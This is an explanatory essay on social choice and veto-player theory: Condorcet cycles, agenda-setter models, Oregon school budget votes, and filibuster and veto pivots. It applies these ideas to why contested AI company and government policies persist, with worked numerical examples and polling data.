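# Why contested AI lab and regulator decisions persist when critics cannot agree

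## When does a policy that most people would change stay in force?

A policy can stay in force for years even though most of the people concerned would prefer a different one. They may want different replacements, so none gets enough support, or they may agree on a replacement that someone has the power to block. Political scientists and economists have studied both situations for decades, mainly in committees, legislatures and referendums. Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) provide newer cases, such as a company's choice to release a model, a government's choice not to legislate, or a treaty conference that ends without a treaty.

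In the United States, for example, President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 that the AI industry would police itself, with voluntary measures such as third-party safety assessments in place of new federal rules. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports the results of a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults that had ended two days earlier. In that poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping its development. Most respondents therefore wanted something firmer than voluntary measures, but it is less clear what they would choose instead. This matters because a policy that most people would change may stay in force if they cannot agree on a replacement.

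### The terms

The *status quo* is the policy or practice now in force. For American federal policy on AI safety testing, it is the voluntary scheme of September 2026.

The *default* is what applies if the people deciding accept no proposal. It is usually the status quo, but the two differ when a law is due to take effect or expire. For example, a legislature might pass a law requiring AI developers to hold a licence from next January, then debate delaying it. During that debate, the status quo is that nobody needs a licence, but the default is that every developer will need one from January.

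An *agenda setter* is the person or body that decides which proposals are put to a decision. An AI company's management is usually the agenda setter for the company's safety framework, its published rules for what it will test and do as its models become more dangerous. Managers draft the revisions, and outside critics can comment but normally cannot put a rival draft to a decision. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the classic model of how much power an agenda setter has.

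Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined *veto players* as the individual or collective actors who must agree to a change in the status quo. The US president is a veto player for federal AI law, because a bill needs the president's signature unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto.

In a *majority vote* between two options, the option that more voters prefer wins. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to developing AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement. Unless there is a tie, a choice between two options always produces a majority. With three or more options, there may be a separate majority for each pair, and these majorities need not consist of the same people.

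A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that a Condorcet winner need not be the first choice of most voters. With four or more options, it need not be anyone's first choice. The *win set* of the status quo is the set of policies that would defeat it under the rules in force. If decisions go by simple majority and the status quo is a Condorcet winner, its win set is empty.

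### A licence, an audit and 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters must settle who decides when an AI company may release a new model. Under C, the present practice, the company decides alone. Under L, it needs a government licence. Under O, outside auditors must approve the model. The voters rank the options as follows:

- 30 voters: C, then L, then O
- 36 voters: L, then C, then O
- 34 voters: O, then L, then C

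C has the fewest first choices, and 70 of the 100 people would replace it. L beats C by 70 to 30 because the supporters of audits also prefer a licence to leaving the company alone. L also beats O, by 66 to 34, so it is the Condorcet winner. But C beats O by the same margin because the supporters of a licence prefer the present practice to audits. They might believe, for example, that auditors paid by the company would lend respectability to releases the auditors ought to stop.

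If only O comes to a vote, C survives with 66 votes, almost two thirds of the total, although 70 voters prefer L to C. An agenda setter who likes C could choose O for this reason, but O may also just be the proposal that somebody finished drafting first. The 66 votes show only that most voters prefer C to O, so a company that cited them as public backing for its own discretion would be misreading them.

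This is a *same-direction split*, in which the critics want the same general kind of change, some outside check on the company, but their division stops them from getting it. Foley and Maskin (2025) describe another way a majority can lose. In their hypothetical election, 45% of voters rank Red first and Purple second, 25% rank Purple first and Red second, and 30% rank Blue first and Purple second. Purple would beat Red 55 to 45 and Blue 70 to 30 head-to-head. Yet Red wins if the seat goes to the candidate with the most first choices, because Purple and Blue divide the vote against Red. Every candidate is on the ballot in that election, whereas in the release example the split does its harm earlier, when somebody decides what to put on the ballot.

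The result for C, L and O depends heavily on second choices. In the example, supporters of a licence reject audits, while supporters of audits would accept a licence. Two small changes that leave every first choice the same produce quite different situations.

| Second choices | L against C | O against C | L against O | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given above | L wins 70–30 | C wins 66–34 | L wins 66–34 | L |
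| The 34 supporters of O put C second | C wins 64–36 | C wins 66–34 | L wins 66–34 | C |
| The 30 supporters of C put O second | L wins 70–30 | C wins 66–34 | O wins 64–36 | None |

If each camp of critics would rather keep C than accept the other camp's reform, C defeats both reforms in a fair vote. Critics then have no grounds to blame the agenda, even though 70 voters want some outside check. L needs only 15 of the 34 audit supporters to prefer it to C, since 36 and 15 make 51. With fewer than 15, the status quo wins on its merits, at least as the voters see them.

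The last row of the table is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which L beats C, C beats O, and O beats L. A majority therefore prefers some other option to whichever one ends up in force. The ranking behind this cycle is plausible, because people who want companies left alone could easily find auditors less objectionable than a licensing office.

Foley and Maskin collect evidence that cycles are rare in elections. Of 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first choices, all but two had a Condorcet winner. But those elections used voting systems other than Condorcet's, and they were between candidates, whom voters can mostly place on a line from left to right. Cycles may be more common in choices between policies. In *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, Kaye (2019) found that polls comparing pairs of Brexit outcomes implied a cycle among the government's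 deal, remaining in the European Union, and leaving without a deal. But in a poll that let people rank all three outcomes, the deal beat both rivals.

After the House of Commons had rejected all fifteen motions on Brexit, C. J. Tyson, writing for VoxEU, tried to reconstruct from the votes how members of Parliament ranked the options. Tyson concluded that the deal would beat leaving without one by an enormous majority, but could not rule out a cycle, because he could not tell from the votes how some large groups of members ranked the other options. Tyson argued that in a cycle, control of procedure matters a great deal and the legal default has an advantage. Britain's legal default was to leave without a deal, even though the status quo was membership.

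Opinion polls on AI rarely contain the rankings needed to tell which row of the table applies. When Fox News asked respondents who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, as Balara reported. In total, 61% chose some public authority, yet the industry was the most common single choice. This may be a real case of the release example, but these are only first choices, so nobody can work out from them whether those who chose the states would prefer Congress to the industry.

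Yes-or-no questions have a different defect because they don't show how people rank the options. Gallup found in 2025 that 54% of Americans wanted the government to create rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to write shared rules together, and 16% would let each company write its own. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently endorsed more than one arrangement, but we don't know which they preferred. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% favour independent review before deployment and about four in five favour letting the government stop a risky system. Those majorities must overlap, and they are consistent with either L or O being the Condorcet winner.

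One survey did include a direct comparison. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which comes from an advocacy group, found that voters preferred required review before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one. That majority is close to the 70 voters who would replace C in the release example. But "required review" leaves open who does the reviewing, and those 70 voters disagree about that.

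### When critics want opposite things

Suppose a different company offers its model only through its own online service. Of 100 people, 35 want a stricter rule that limits access to vetted customers. Another 35 want a looser rule under which the company would publish the model's weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone could run or modify it. The remaining 30 are content with the present rule. Each group of critics prefers the present rule to the other group's proposal.

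Here too, 70 of the 100 people would change the policy, but 35 want a stricter rule and 35 want a looser one. The present rule beats each alternative by 65 to 35, because people who want a change in one direction prefer the present rule to a change in the other. That makes it the Condorcet winner, even though fewer people rank it first than either rival. This is an *opposite-direction split*. The rule would survive even if every proposal came to a vote, so no agenda setter is needed to explain why it stays in force.

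A theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948 gives the general reason. Suppose the options lie along a line, here from loose to strict, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Foley and Maskin call such preferences single-peaked. Then the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. If the 100 people are ordered by how strict a rule they want, the 50th and 51st are both among the 30 who like the current rule. Even a slight tightening fails, because those 30 and the 35 who want a looser rule all vote against it.

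Keeping the rule is therefore consistent with majority rule. Although 70 people are dissatisfied with it, they want opposing changes, and adopting either camp's proposal would leave 65 people worse off in their own view.

Two things could still change this conclusion. First, majority votes don't measure how strongly people feel, and someone who thinks intensity should count may judge the outcome differently. Second, policies often have several parts. Miller gives an example with three voters and two issues that is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose the issues are whether a company should submit to outside tests and whether it should release open weights. The first voter wants both. The second wants tests without open weights, and cares more about the weights. The third wants open weights without tests, and cares more about the tests. Each measure has a two-to-one majority, but the second and third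 voters both prefer neither measure to both together, so the package loses. Critics who want to move a policy in opposite directions may therefore be able to agree on a trade when a second issue is involved.

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% held this view, while 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. Opinion on the pace of development leans the same way. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". The corresponding figures were 64% and 8% in the Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. An even public split between people who want more regulation and people who want less is therefore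 a poor explanation for light federal rules. If regulation varied only from less to more, the Annenberg figures would imply that a majority would support some sufficiently small increase. They do not show whether a majority would support a large increase, or whether it would prefer a licence or an audit.

### When critics agree and a veto stops them

In a *blocked agreement*, a replacement has enough support to win an ordinary majority vote, but a gatekeeper who keeps proposals off the agenda, a veto or a high voting threshold stops it. The clearest recent AI case is the November 2026 meeting in Geneva where the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can veto a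 proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that found 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That figure is about three quarters of the membership, though being open to talks is weaker than support.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in its last days. It began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of the final Saturday, it had become a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The parties gave an expert group two more years and postponed deciding whether its text would be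 binding.

The supporters disagreed among themselves, and a dozen states had wanted a one-year deadline. But the mandate failed because Russia kept refusing the wording, even as the majority made concessions on it. Better coordination among the critics would rescue L in the release example, but it would have achieved little in Geneva.

Whether the outcome was bad depends on what one thinks of the veto. Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A treaty would not cover the weapons of the largest military powers if they refused to join, so their consent has a practical importance that a count of 98 states does not reflect. The opposing view is that requiring consensus lets a few states delay rules that most of the others want to start writing. Løvold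 thinks the states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention.

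## How does control over proposals protect a policy?

In Geneva, states that opposed a treaty stopped it when the proposal came up for decision. An agenda setter can protect a policy earlier, by keeping rival proposals from coming to a vote. The same control can also help a setter push a change further than most voters would like. Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 model covers both cases, and in both the outcome depends heavily on the default.

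### One proposal, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal had local budgets in mind. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a level of spending, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level the law fixed in advance, which the superintendent cannot change. Voters have single-peaked preferences, as in Black's theorem. The superintendent knows these preferences and proposes the level she likes best among those that at least half the voters will accept.

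Their setter wants as large a budget as possible, but the reasoning applies to any policy that runs from less to more. Suppose the policy is how strictly AI companies must test a model before releasing it, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10. The median voter's favourite is 6. Preferences are also symmetric, meaning each voter prefers whichever of two options is closer to their favourite.

Suppose the median voter's favourite is 6, the default is 3 and the setter wants 10. If she proposes 10, she loses, because 10 is four steps from 6 and the default is only three. A proposal of 9 is exactly as far from 6 as the default is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so 9 passes with the support of the median voter and everyone who wants a rule stricter than 6. The median voter is no better off than under the default. A majority would have chosen 6 over 9, but the setter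 did not put 6 to a vote.

Now suppose the setter wants 2. A majority would accept anything above 3 and up to 9 over the default of 3, but she prefers 3 to all of those options, and anything below 3 would lose. She therefore proposes nothing, and the rule stays at 3. This is *gatekeeping*, and it can work even when the critics agree. Most voters would back a move to 4, 5 or 6, but they cannot put one on the ballot.

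With the default at 6, every proposal loses, whatever the setter wants. The table adds some other defaults.

| Default | Proposals that would pass | Result if the setter wants 10 | Result if the setter wants 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0, up to 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | Above 3, up to 9 | 9 | 3 (no proposal) |
| 5 | Above 5, up to 7 | 7 | 5 (no proposal) |
| 6 | None | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | From 4 to just below 8 | 8 (no proposal) | 4 |

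Gatekeeping can protect strict rules as well as lax ones. If the default is 8, a setter who wants 10 can keep it by not reopening the question, even though most voters find it too strict. A new setter who wants 2 can bring the rule down to 4, which is as far below the median voter's favourite as 8 is above it.

The median voter decides all these cases because preferences are symmetric. Romer and Rosenthal show that without symmetry the setter may need a different voter's support, and that which voter she needs can change with the default.

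### Why a worse default helps a setter who wants change

A setter who wants 10 gets 7 if the default is 5, 9 if it is 3, and 10 if it is 0. The further the default falls below what the median voter wants, the more that voter will accept to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal describe this as a threat, although the setter doesn't need to threaten anyone as long as she controls the only alternative to the default.

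They illustrate it with a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, provided one is worth building at all, does not depend on the condition of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper.

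An expiry date can remove the protection that a rule has as the median voter's favourite. Suppose the testing rule stands at 6, where no proposal can beat it, but the law behind it runs out in December and leaves no rule at all. The status quo is still 6, but the default is now 0. A setter who wants 10 can now get it. One who wants 2 can also succeed, because everyone whose favourite is above 1 would rather have a weak rule than none.

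Romer and Rosenthal objected to a bill then before the US Congress that would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised and reviewed from zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate wasteful programmes. But an agency that controlled the proposals could exploit the prospect of a zero budget for any programme that most legislators wanted to keep. Romer and Rosenthal thought a default above zero would control budgets better for important areas of spending. Similarly, they concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some local tax without asking them, because this raises the default and leaves voters with less to lose if they reject a proposal.

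### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model because its school districts had very different defaults for reasons that had little to do with current opinion. State law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916 and increased by 6% a year. In many districts this amount was zero. Anything above it needed the voters' approval. Under the setter model, districts with low defaults should spend more, whereas the default should not affect spending if referendums simply deliver what the median voter wants.

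*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes in 1971. Sixty-nine passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. The threat of closure was real, since some Oregon districts had closed their schools for several months after voters rejected a budget.

Researchers estimated that a district needed a default budget of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% larger than those just above it. The 14.3% figure comes from a statistical model of differences between districts, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it is nearly three times its standard error. Above the threshold, the theory makes no firm prediction, because when turnout is uncertain, a higher default could go with either larger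 or smaller proposals.

The threat also depended on what voters believed. A district would have received state aid, which averaged $229 per student, even if its budget failed, but the results were consistent with voters acting as if the aid did not exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. School officials therefore benefited because the default looked worse to voters than it was.

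The 1978 model explains the defeats less well. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Romer and Rosenthal extended the model to uncertain turnout and repeated elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). In that version, a setter should start with a high proposal and reduce it after each defeat. Most Oregon districts that lost cut their proposals little or not at all. Of the 42, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut theirs by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per student.

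Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that officials learned from the size of a defeat, but with so few repeat votes, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Officials may also have had little reason to give way. Turnout tended to rise at later votes, and some voters may have changed sides as closure approached. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed an identical one after more women with school-age children turned out. If the threat of closure grows with each defeat, resubmitting the same proposal can be a sensible strategy.

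A change in the law later provided a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that let a district that lost its vote spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared this period with the earlier one, when defaults were often zero or very low. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default, as the model predicts. Other conditions may have changed in those years too, but a comparison over time within one state is less affected by permanent differences between districts.

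The safety net would not necessarily have brought budgets down to what the median voter wanted. In the model, a district that had reached 9 under the old threat would now have 9 as its default. Voters could refuse any further increase, but they could not propose a cut, and a setter who wanted 10 would have no reason to propose one. The law protected last year's budget in dollars, so inflation would gradually reduce its real value.

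Elsewhere, the results depended on what officials wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 school districts in New York State, 142 of which lost their first budget vote. Large districts acted more like setters seeking the biggest possible budget, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* likewise found that, in Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, large districts used low defaults and the implicit threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

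Romer and Rosenthal co-wrote most of these studies, all of which concern officials who wanted to change something. Gatekeeping is harder to measure because a setter who is content with the default doesn't call a vote, so there is no result to study. The school budget studies support the gatekeeping half of the model only indirectly, by showing that control over proposals and the level of the default affect results roughly as the model predicts.

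### Several issues at once

The median voter's favourite beats every other policy on the strictness scale because the scale has only one dimension. Policies with several parts usually have no such winner, because voters who agree about one part may disagree about another, and a new majority can form around each new package. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that with two or more issues, a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other. His proof assumed that voters prefer whichever package is closer to their ideal. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. The chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

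An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, is small enough to check by hand. Three voters rank four policies, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The default is Z. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. All three voters prefer Z to W, so if she proposes W first, she loses unanimously. Instead she proposes Y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to Z. Then she proposes X, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to Y. Finally she proposes W, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to X. After three votes, each won by two to one, W has replaced Z, although all three voters like it less.

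The setter is so powerful in this story partly because the voters never look further than the next vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that she must also know everyone's preferences, and that voters must be willing to switch for very small improvements. The chain may need an impractical number of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one extreme to another. Feld and colleagues show that moving a policy towards the centre of opinion is generally much easier than moving it away.

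The order of voting also matters. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally amend a bill first and then vote on whether to pass the final version or keep the status quo. Under this order, the setter can pass only a policy that beats the status quo directly. In the example, only Y beats Z, so she gets Y. She is in effect making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Oregon.

Voters who look ahead can also restrain her if she has to announce her full list of proposals in advance. Feld and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast that limits what she can then achieve. In the example, the best she can get is X, by announcing that she will propose X and then Y. A majority prefers Z to X, but the voters know that if they reject X, Y will come next and defeat Z. So they are actually choosing between X and Y, and voters 1 and 2 choose X.

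### A setter who can keep proposing

Ali and colleagues removed the fixed list, so the setter in their model chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The number of rounds is known, the winner of each round becomes the default for the next, and the policy that wins the last round takes effect. Voters look ahead correctly, and neither they nor the setter can commit to future choices. With three rounds, the setter in the example still gets W, so foresight doesn't protect the voters as it did with the fixed list.

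We can work backwards from the last round, when the proposer will put forward her favourite among the policies that can beat the current default. If the default in that round is Z, the result will be Y. If it is Y, the result will be X, and if it is X, the result will be W.

With two rounds left and Z as the default, she proposes Y. The voters know that accepting Y will lead to X in the last round, while rejecting it will lead to Y. A majority prefers X to Y, so the proposal passes. Two rounds starting from Z therefore end at X. By the same reasoning, two rounds starting from Y end at W.

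In the first of three rounds she again proposes Y. If the voters accept it, they will end up with W, and if they reject it, with X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so the proposal passes, and they support her again in each remaining round.

Voters 1 and 3 would both rather have kept Z. They could keep it by agreeing to reject every proposal, but the agreement would collapse in the last round, when the setter would offer Y, which voter 3 prefers to Z. Voter 1 can foresee this, so has no reason to hold out. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voters could protect themselves by voting in blocs.

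Ali and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the choice is *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. If there are n options, she needs at most n − 1 rounds. If policies vary continuously, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes, given enough rounds.

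A choice along a single line is usually not manipulable. On the strictness scale, a setter who wants 10 and starts from 3 gets 9 in one round, and further rounds don't help her because a majority would reject any move from 9 towards 10. With two issues, the choice is not manipulable whenever her favourite lies outside the range of compromises among the voters' favourites. With three or more issues, it is almost always manipulable if voters prefer whichever package is closer to their ideal. The setter then gets what she wants even if the voters agree closely with one another and her favourite is far from theirs.

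The setter can also make a choice manipulable by adding something to it, such as money for particular groups. If she can transfer benefits freely, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. The method also works under higher thresholds, as long as no single voter has a veto. A setter may therefore gain by bundling a simple question with other issues, even ones on which she already has what she wants.

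The setter also needs a deadline. If proposals can continue indefinitely, the setter in the example gets only Y. Voters will not let her move from Y to X, because they know she would then go on to W, and a majority prefers Y to W. She cannot credibly promise to stop at X. Ali and colleagues show that a setter never does better with an open-ended process than with a single offer, which gives her a motive to invent a deadline where none exists. This result assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, found that when each voter has some private information, a setter who keeps proposing until something passes can benefit from being free to make another offer.

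These theorems rest on demanding assumptions. Even on a single question about money, Oregon's school officials misjudged what voters would accept in more than a third of first votes. A setter steering a group through several rounds on several issues would need to know much more than they did. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that the chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, but that is much less than always getting their favourite outcome.

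### How far majority approval restrains a setter

A setter can propose a policy far from majority opinion and still win majority approval. The need for approval restrains her most when there is one issue, one offer and a default that the median voter likes. On the strictness scale, she cannot get beyond 7 if the default is 5, but she can reach 10 if the default is 0. In each case, a yes vote shows only that most voters preferred the proposal to what they expected to happen without it.

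Someone who controls which proposals are considered needs nobody's approval to keep the present policy. If an AI company's managers alone can propose revisions to its safety framework, and the framework has no expiry date, they can keep it without persuading outside critics that it is good. A committee chair can likewise keep an existing law in place by never scheduling a bill that would change it. Such policies can survive even when large majorities oppose them, whether or not the critics agree on a replacement.

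Critics who do agree need a way to make their own proposal. With the default at 3 and the setter's proposal at 9, a rival proposal of 6 would beat both. Voters offered only one version of a change, as Australians were in the 1999 vote on becoming a republic, cannot choose another. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure that has no monopoly setter and selects the Condorcet winner in a single round of voting, but the analysis assumes that everyone's favourite policy is public knowledge. Opening the agenda may be less reliable without that information. *Political resource allocation*, an article on voter initiatives, found that letting voters make their own proposals always helps them if their representatives are faithful to their wishes. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how far representatives depart from those wishes and how uncertain the representatives are about what voters want.

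## How do vetoes and high thresholds protect a policy?

Letting critics make their own proposals helps them only if those proposals can pass. Many decisions require every one of several bodies to consent, or 60% or two thirds of voters to agree, rather than a simple majority. Under such rules, a policy can survive even when anyone may propose a change and most people want one.

### The overlap between veto players

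*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) explains how hard a policy is to change when several actors, called veto players, must all agree to the change. They can replace the status quo only with a policy that each of them prefers to it, and the set of such policies is called the win set. If the win set is small or empty, policy cannot move far, which Tsebelis calls *policy stability*.

Suppose three officials must all agree to any change in the testing rules, using the same 0-to-10 scale and assumptions about preferences as before. Their favourites are 3, 5 and 8. If the rule stands at 2, the official who prefers 3 will accept anything up to 4, because 2 and 4 are equally far from her favourite. The other two would accept larger increases, but they need her consent, so the rule can move only to a point between 2 and 4.

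If the rule stands anywhere from 3 to 8, nobody can change it, because the official at 3 refuses to make it stricter and the official at 8 refuses to make it looser.

| Status quo | Changes that officials at 3, 5 and 8 all accept | Changes that pass if an official at 9 must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0, up to 6 | Above 0, up to 6 |
| 2 | Above 2, up to 4 | Above 2, up to 4 |
| 5 | None | None |
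| 8.5 | From 7.5 to just below 8.5 | None |
| 10 | From 6 to just below 10 | From 8 to just below 10 |

Adding an official at 9 widens the protected range to 3 through 9. Adding one at 6 instead would change nothing, because she would agree to any change that the officials at 3 and 8 both accept. Tsebelis calls this the *absorption rule*. On a single line, only the two most extreme veto players determine the protected range, so counting the players can mislead. Ten officials with favourites between 5 and 6 protect only the policies between 5 and 6, while two officials at 3 and 8 protect everything between 3 and 8.

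A larger win set gives an agenda setter more to gain. If the official at 8 made the only proposal, she would move a rule at 0 to 6, but a rule at 2 only to 4. If the rule is at 5, it makes no difference who proposes.

Within the protected range, a rule can survive for different reasons. A rule at 5 survives because of an opposite-direction split, and it would also survive a simple majority vote. A rule at 4 survives because of a blocked agreement, in which the official at 3 stops the other two from making the rule stricter. Someone who knew only that the rule had survived could not tell which of these had happened.

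All this assumes a single issue. When there are several, officials who care about different issues can trade, as critics with opposite aims sometimes can. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that Tsebelis excludes such trades by assuming that each player gives every issue equal weight and that nobody offers side payments. Without those assumptions, even many veto players might easily agree. Tsebelis accepts that promises about other issues could make almost any outcome acceptable, but leaves them out because they would make systematic analysis impossible.

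### Filibusters and overrides

A rule that requires 60 votes out of 100 can make one member's consent decisive, even though no single member has a formal veto. Krehbiel built a model of American lawmaking on this point in *Pivotal Politics*. In the book's order of play, as MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces it, the median legislator first proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. Opponents may then filibuster, or block the bill by refusing to let debate end, and stopping them takes three fifths of the votes. If the bill survives, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with two thirds of the votes.

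Suppose Congress is one chamber of 100 members, ranked from the one who wants the loosest testing rule to the one who wants the strictest. The 34th member's preferred level of strictness is 4, the 41st's is 5, the median is 6, the 60th's is 7 and the 67th's is 8. Supporters of a stricter rule need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so they must win over the 41st member. If the president vetoes their bill, they need 67 votes and must also win over the 34th. Supporters of a looser rule need the 60th member to end a filibuster and the 67th to override a veto.

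Now suppose the president's favourite is 2. She will veto almost any stricter rule but sign a looser one. The member at 4 can then block tightening and the member at 7 can block loosening, so no rule between 4 and 7 can change. A rule at 4 would survive even if the other 66 members on the strict side all wanted to tighten it. Under simple majority rule without a president, it would move to 6.

Policies outside the protected range can change, but often only partly. A rule at 3 can rise only to 5, because the member at 4 will not help to override a veto of anything stricter. If the rule starts at 1, which that member likes even less than 3, the median legislator can get her favourite, 6.

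A new president can make a protected policy possible to change, even if Congress stays the same. If the next president's preferred rule is at 9, she will sign stricter rules, so their supporters need to win over only the 41st member. The rule at 4 can then move to 6, and the protected range shifts to between 5 and 8. Even if the president agreed exactly with the median legislator, the filibuster would still protect every rule between 5 and 7. Krehbiel therefore argues that gridlock is normal in Washington, even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency.

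The model predicts that Congress will pass fewer important laws when the protected range is wider. Earlier tests had not found strong support for this prediction, but they counted all major laws, including ones that did not involve the left-right disagreement the model concerns. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (Gray and Jenkins, 2017) counted ideological and non-ideological laws separately. A wider range went with fewer ideological laws, as predicted, and with more non-ideological ones. The separation makes sense in theory, though the result depends on how researchers decide which laws are ideological.

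The veto is powerful. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, report that presidents issued 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, and that Congress overrode only 104 of them, or 7%. These figures leave out any bill that Congress softened or abandoned because it expected a veto. McCarty and Poole also used votes from 1961 to 1986 to test a model in which Congress proposes bills and the president can only accept or refuse them. They found strong evidence for the model's basic structure but rejected several of its predictions. They suggest that presidents may also influence what Congress proposes, or that each side may be unsure what the other will accept.

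A veto is useful only to someone who can accept the default, meaning what happens if no new decision is made. *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (Kiewiet and McCubbins) studied the budgets of 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War. If no budget passed in time, Congress usually adopted a stopgap that held an agency at the previous year's spending or less. A president who wanted to spend less than Congress could therefore credibly threaten a veto, but one who wanted to spend more could not, because a veto would leave the agency with even less money. In the data, presidents' requests affected budgets much more when they asked for less than Congress wanted. With American farm price supports, the veto instead helps a president who wants to spend more, because without a new law the supports revert to levels set in 1938, which are much higher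 than current ones.

### Why people refuse a change they would accept for a year

So far, we have assumed that each veto player compares a proposal only with the current status quo. But most laws stay in force until somebody changes them, so a law agreed now becomes the status quo in later negotiations. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) shows that this can make people refuse changes they would otherwise welcome.

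Public spending is one example. In a recession, both parties may want to spend more, but in normal times one would like to keep spending high and the other would like to cut it. Fiscal conservatives may oppose an increase during the recession because they expect the other party to veto a cut afterwards. In a boom, their opponents may refuse a cut because they expect fiscal conservatives to veto a later increase.

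A two-year example shows how this works. Suppose spending starts low and two parties must both agree to any change. In a recession year, high spending is worth 4 more than low spending to the first party and 1 more to the second. In a normal year, it is worth 2 more to the first party and 4 less to the second. This year is a recession year, and next year is equally likely to be a recession year or a normal one.

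Both parties would vote for high spending this year if the increase expired automatically at the end of the year. But if high spending carries over and next year is normal, the first party will veto a cut. The second party therefore weighs a certain gain of 1 this year against an even chance of losing 4 next year, an expected loss of 2. It refuses the increase, so both parties go through the recession with a policy that neither wants.

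The choice of default matters only in years when the parties disagree. In another recession, both would vote for high spending whatever the default was. Each party's caution therefore depends on what it wants when the two disagree, not on its average view. A party that usually likes high spending, but less than its opponent does, will still defend low spending as the default.

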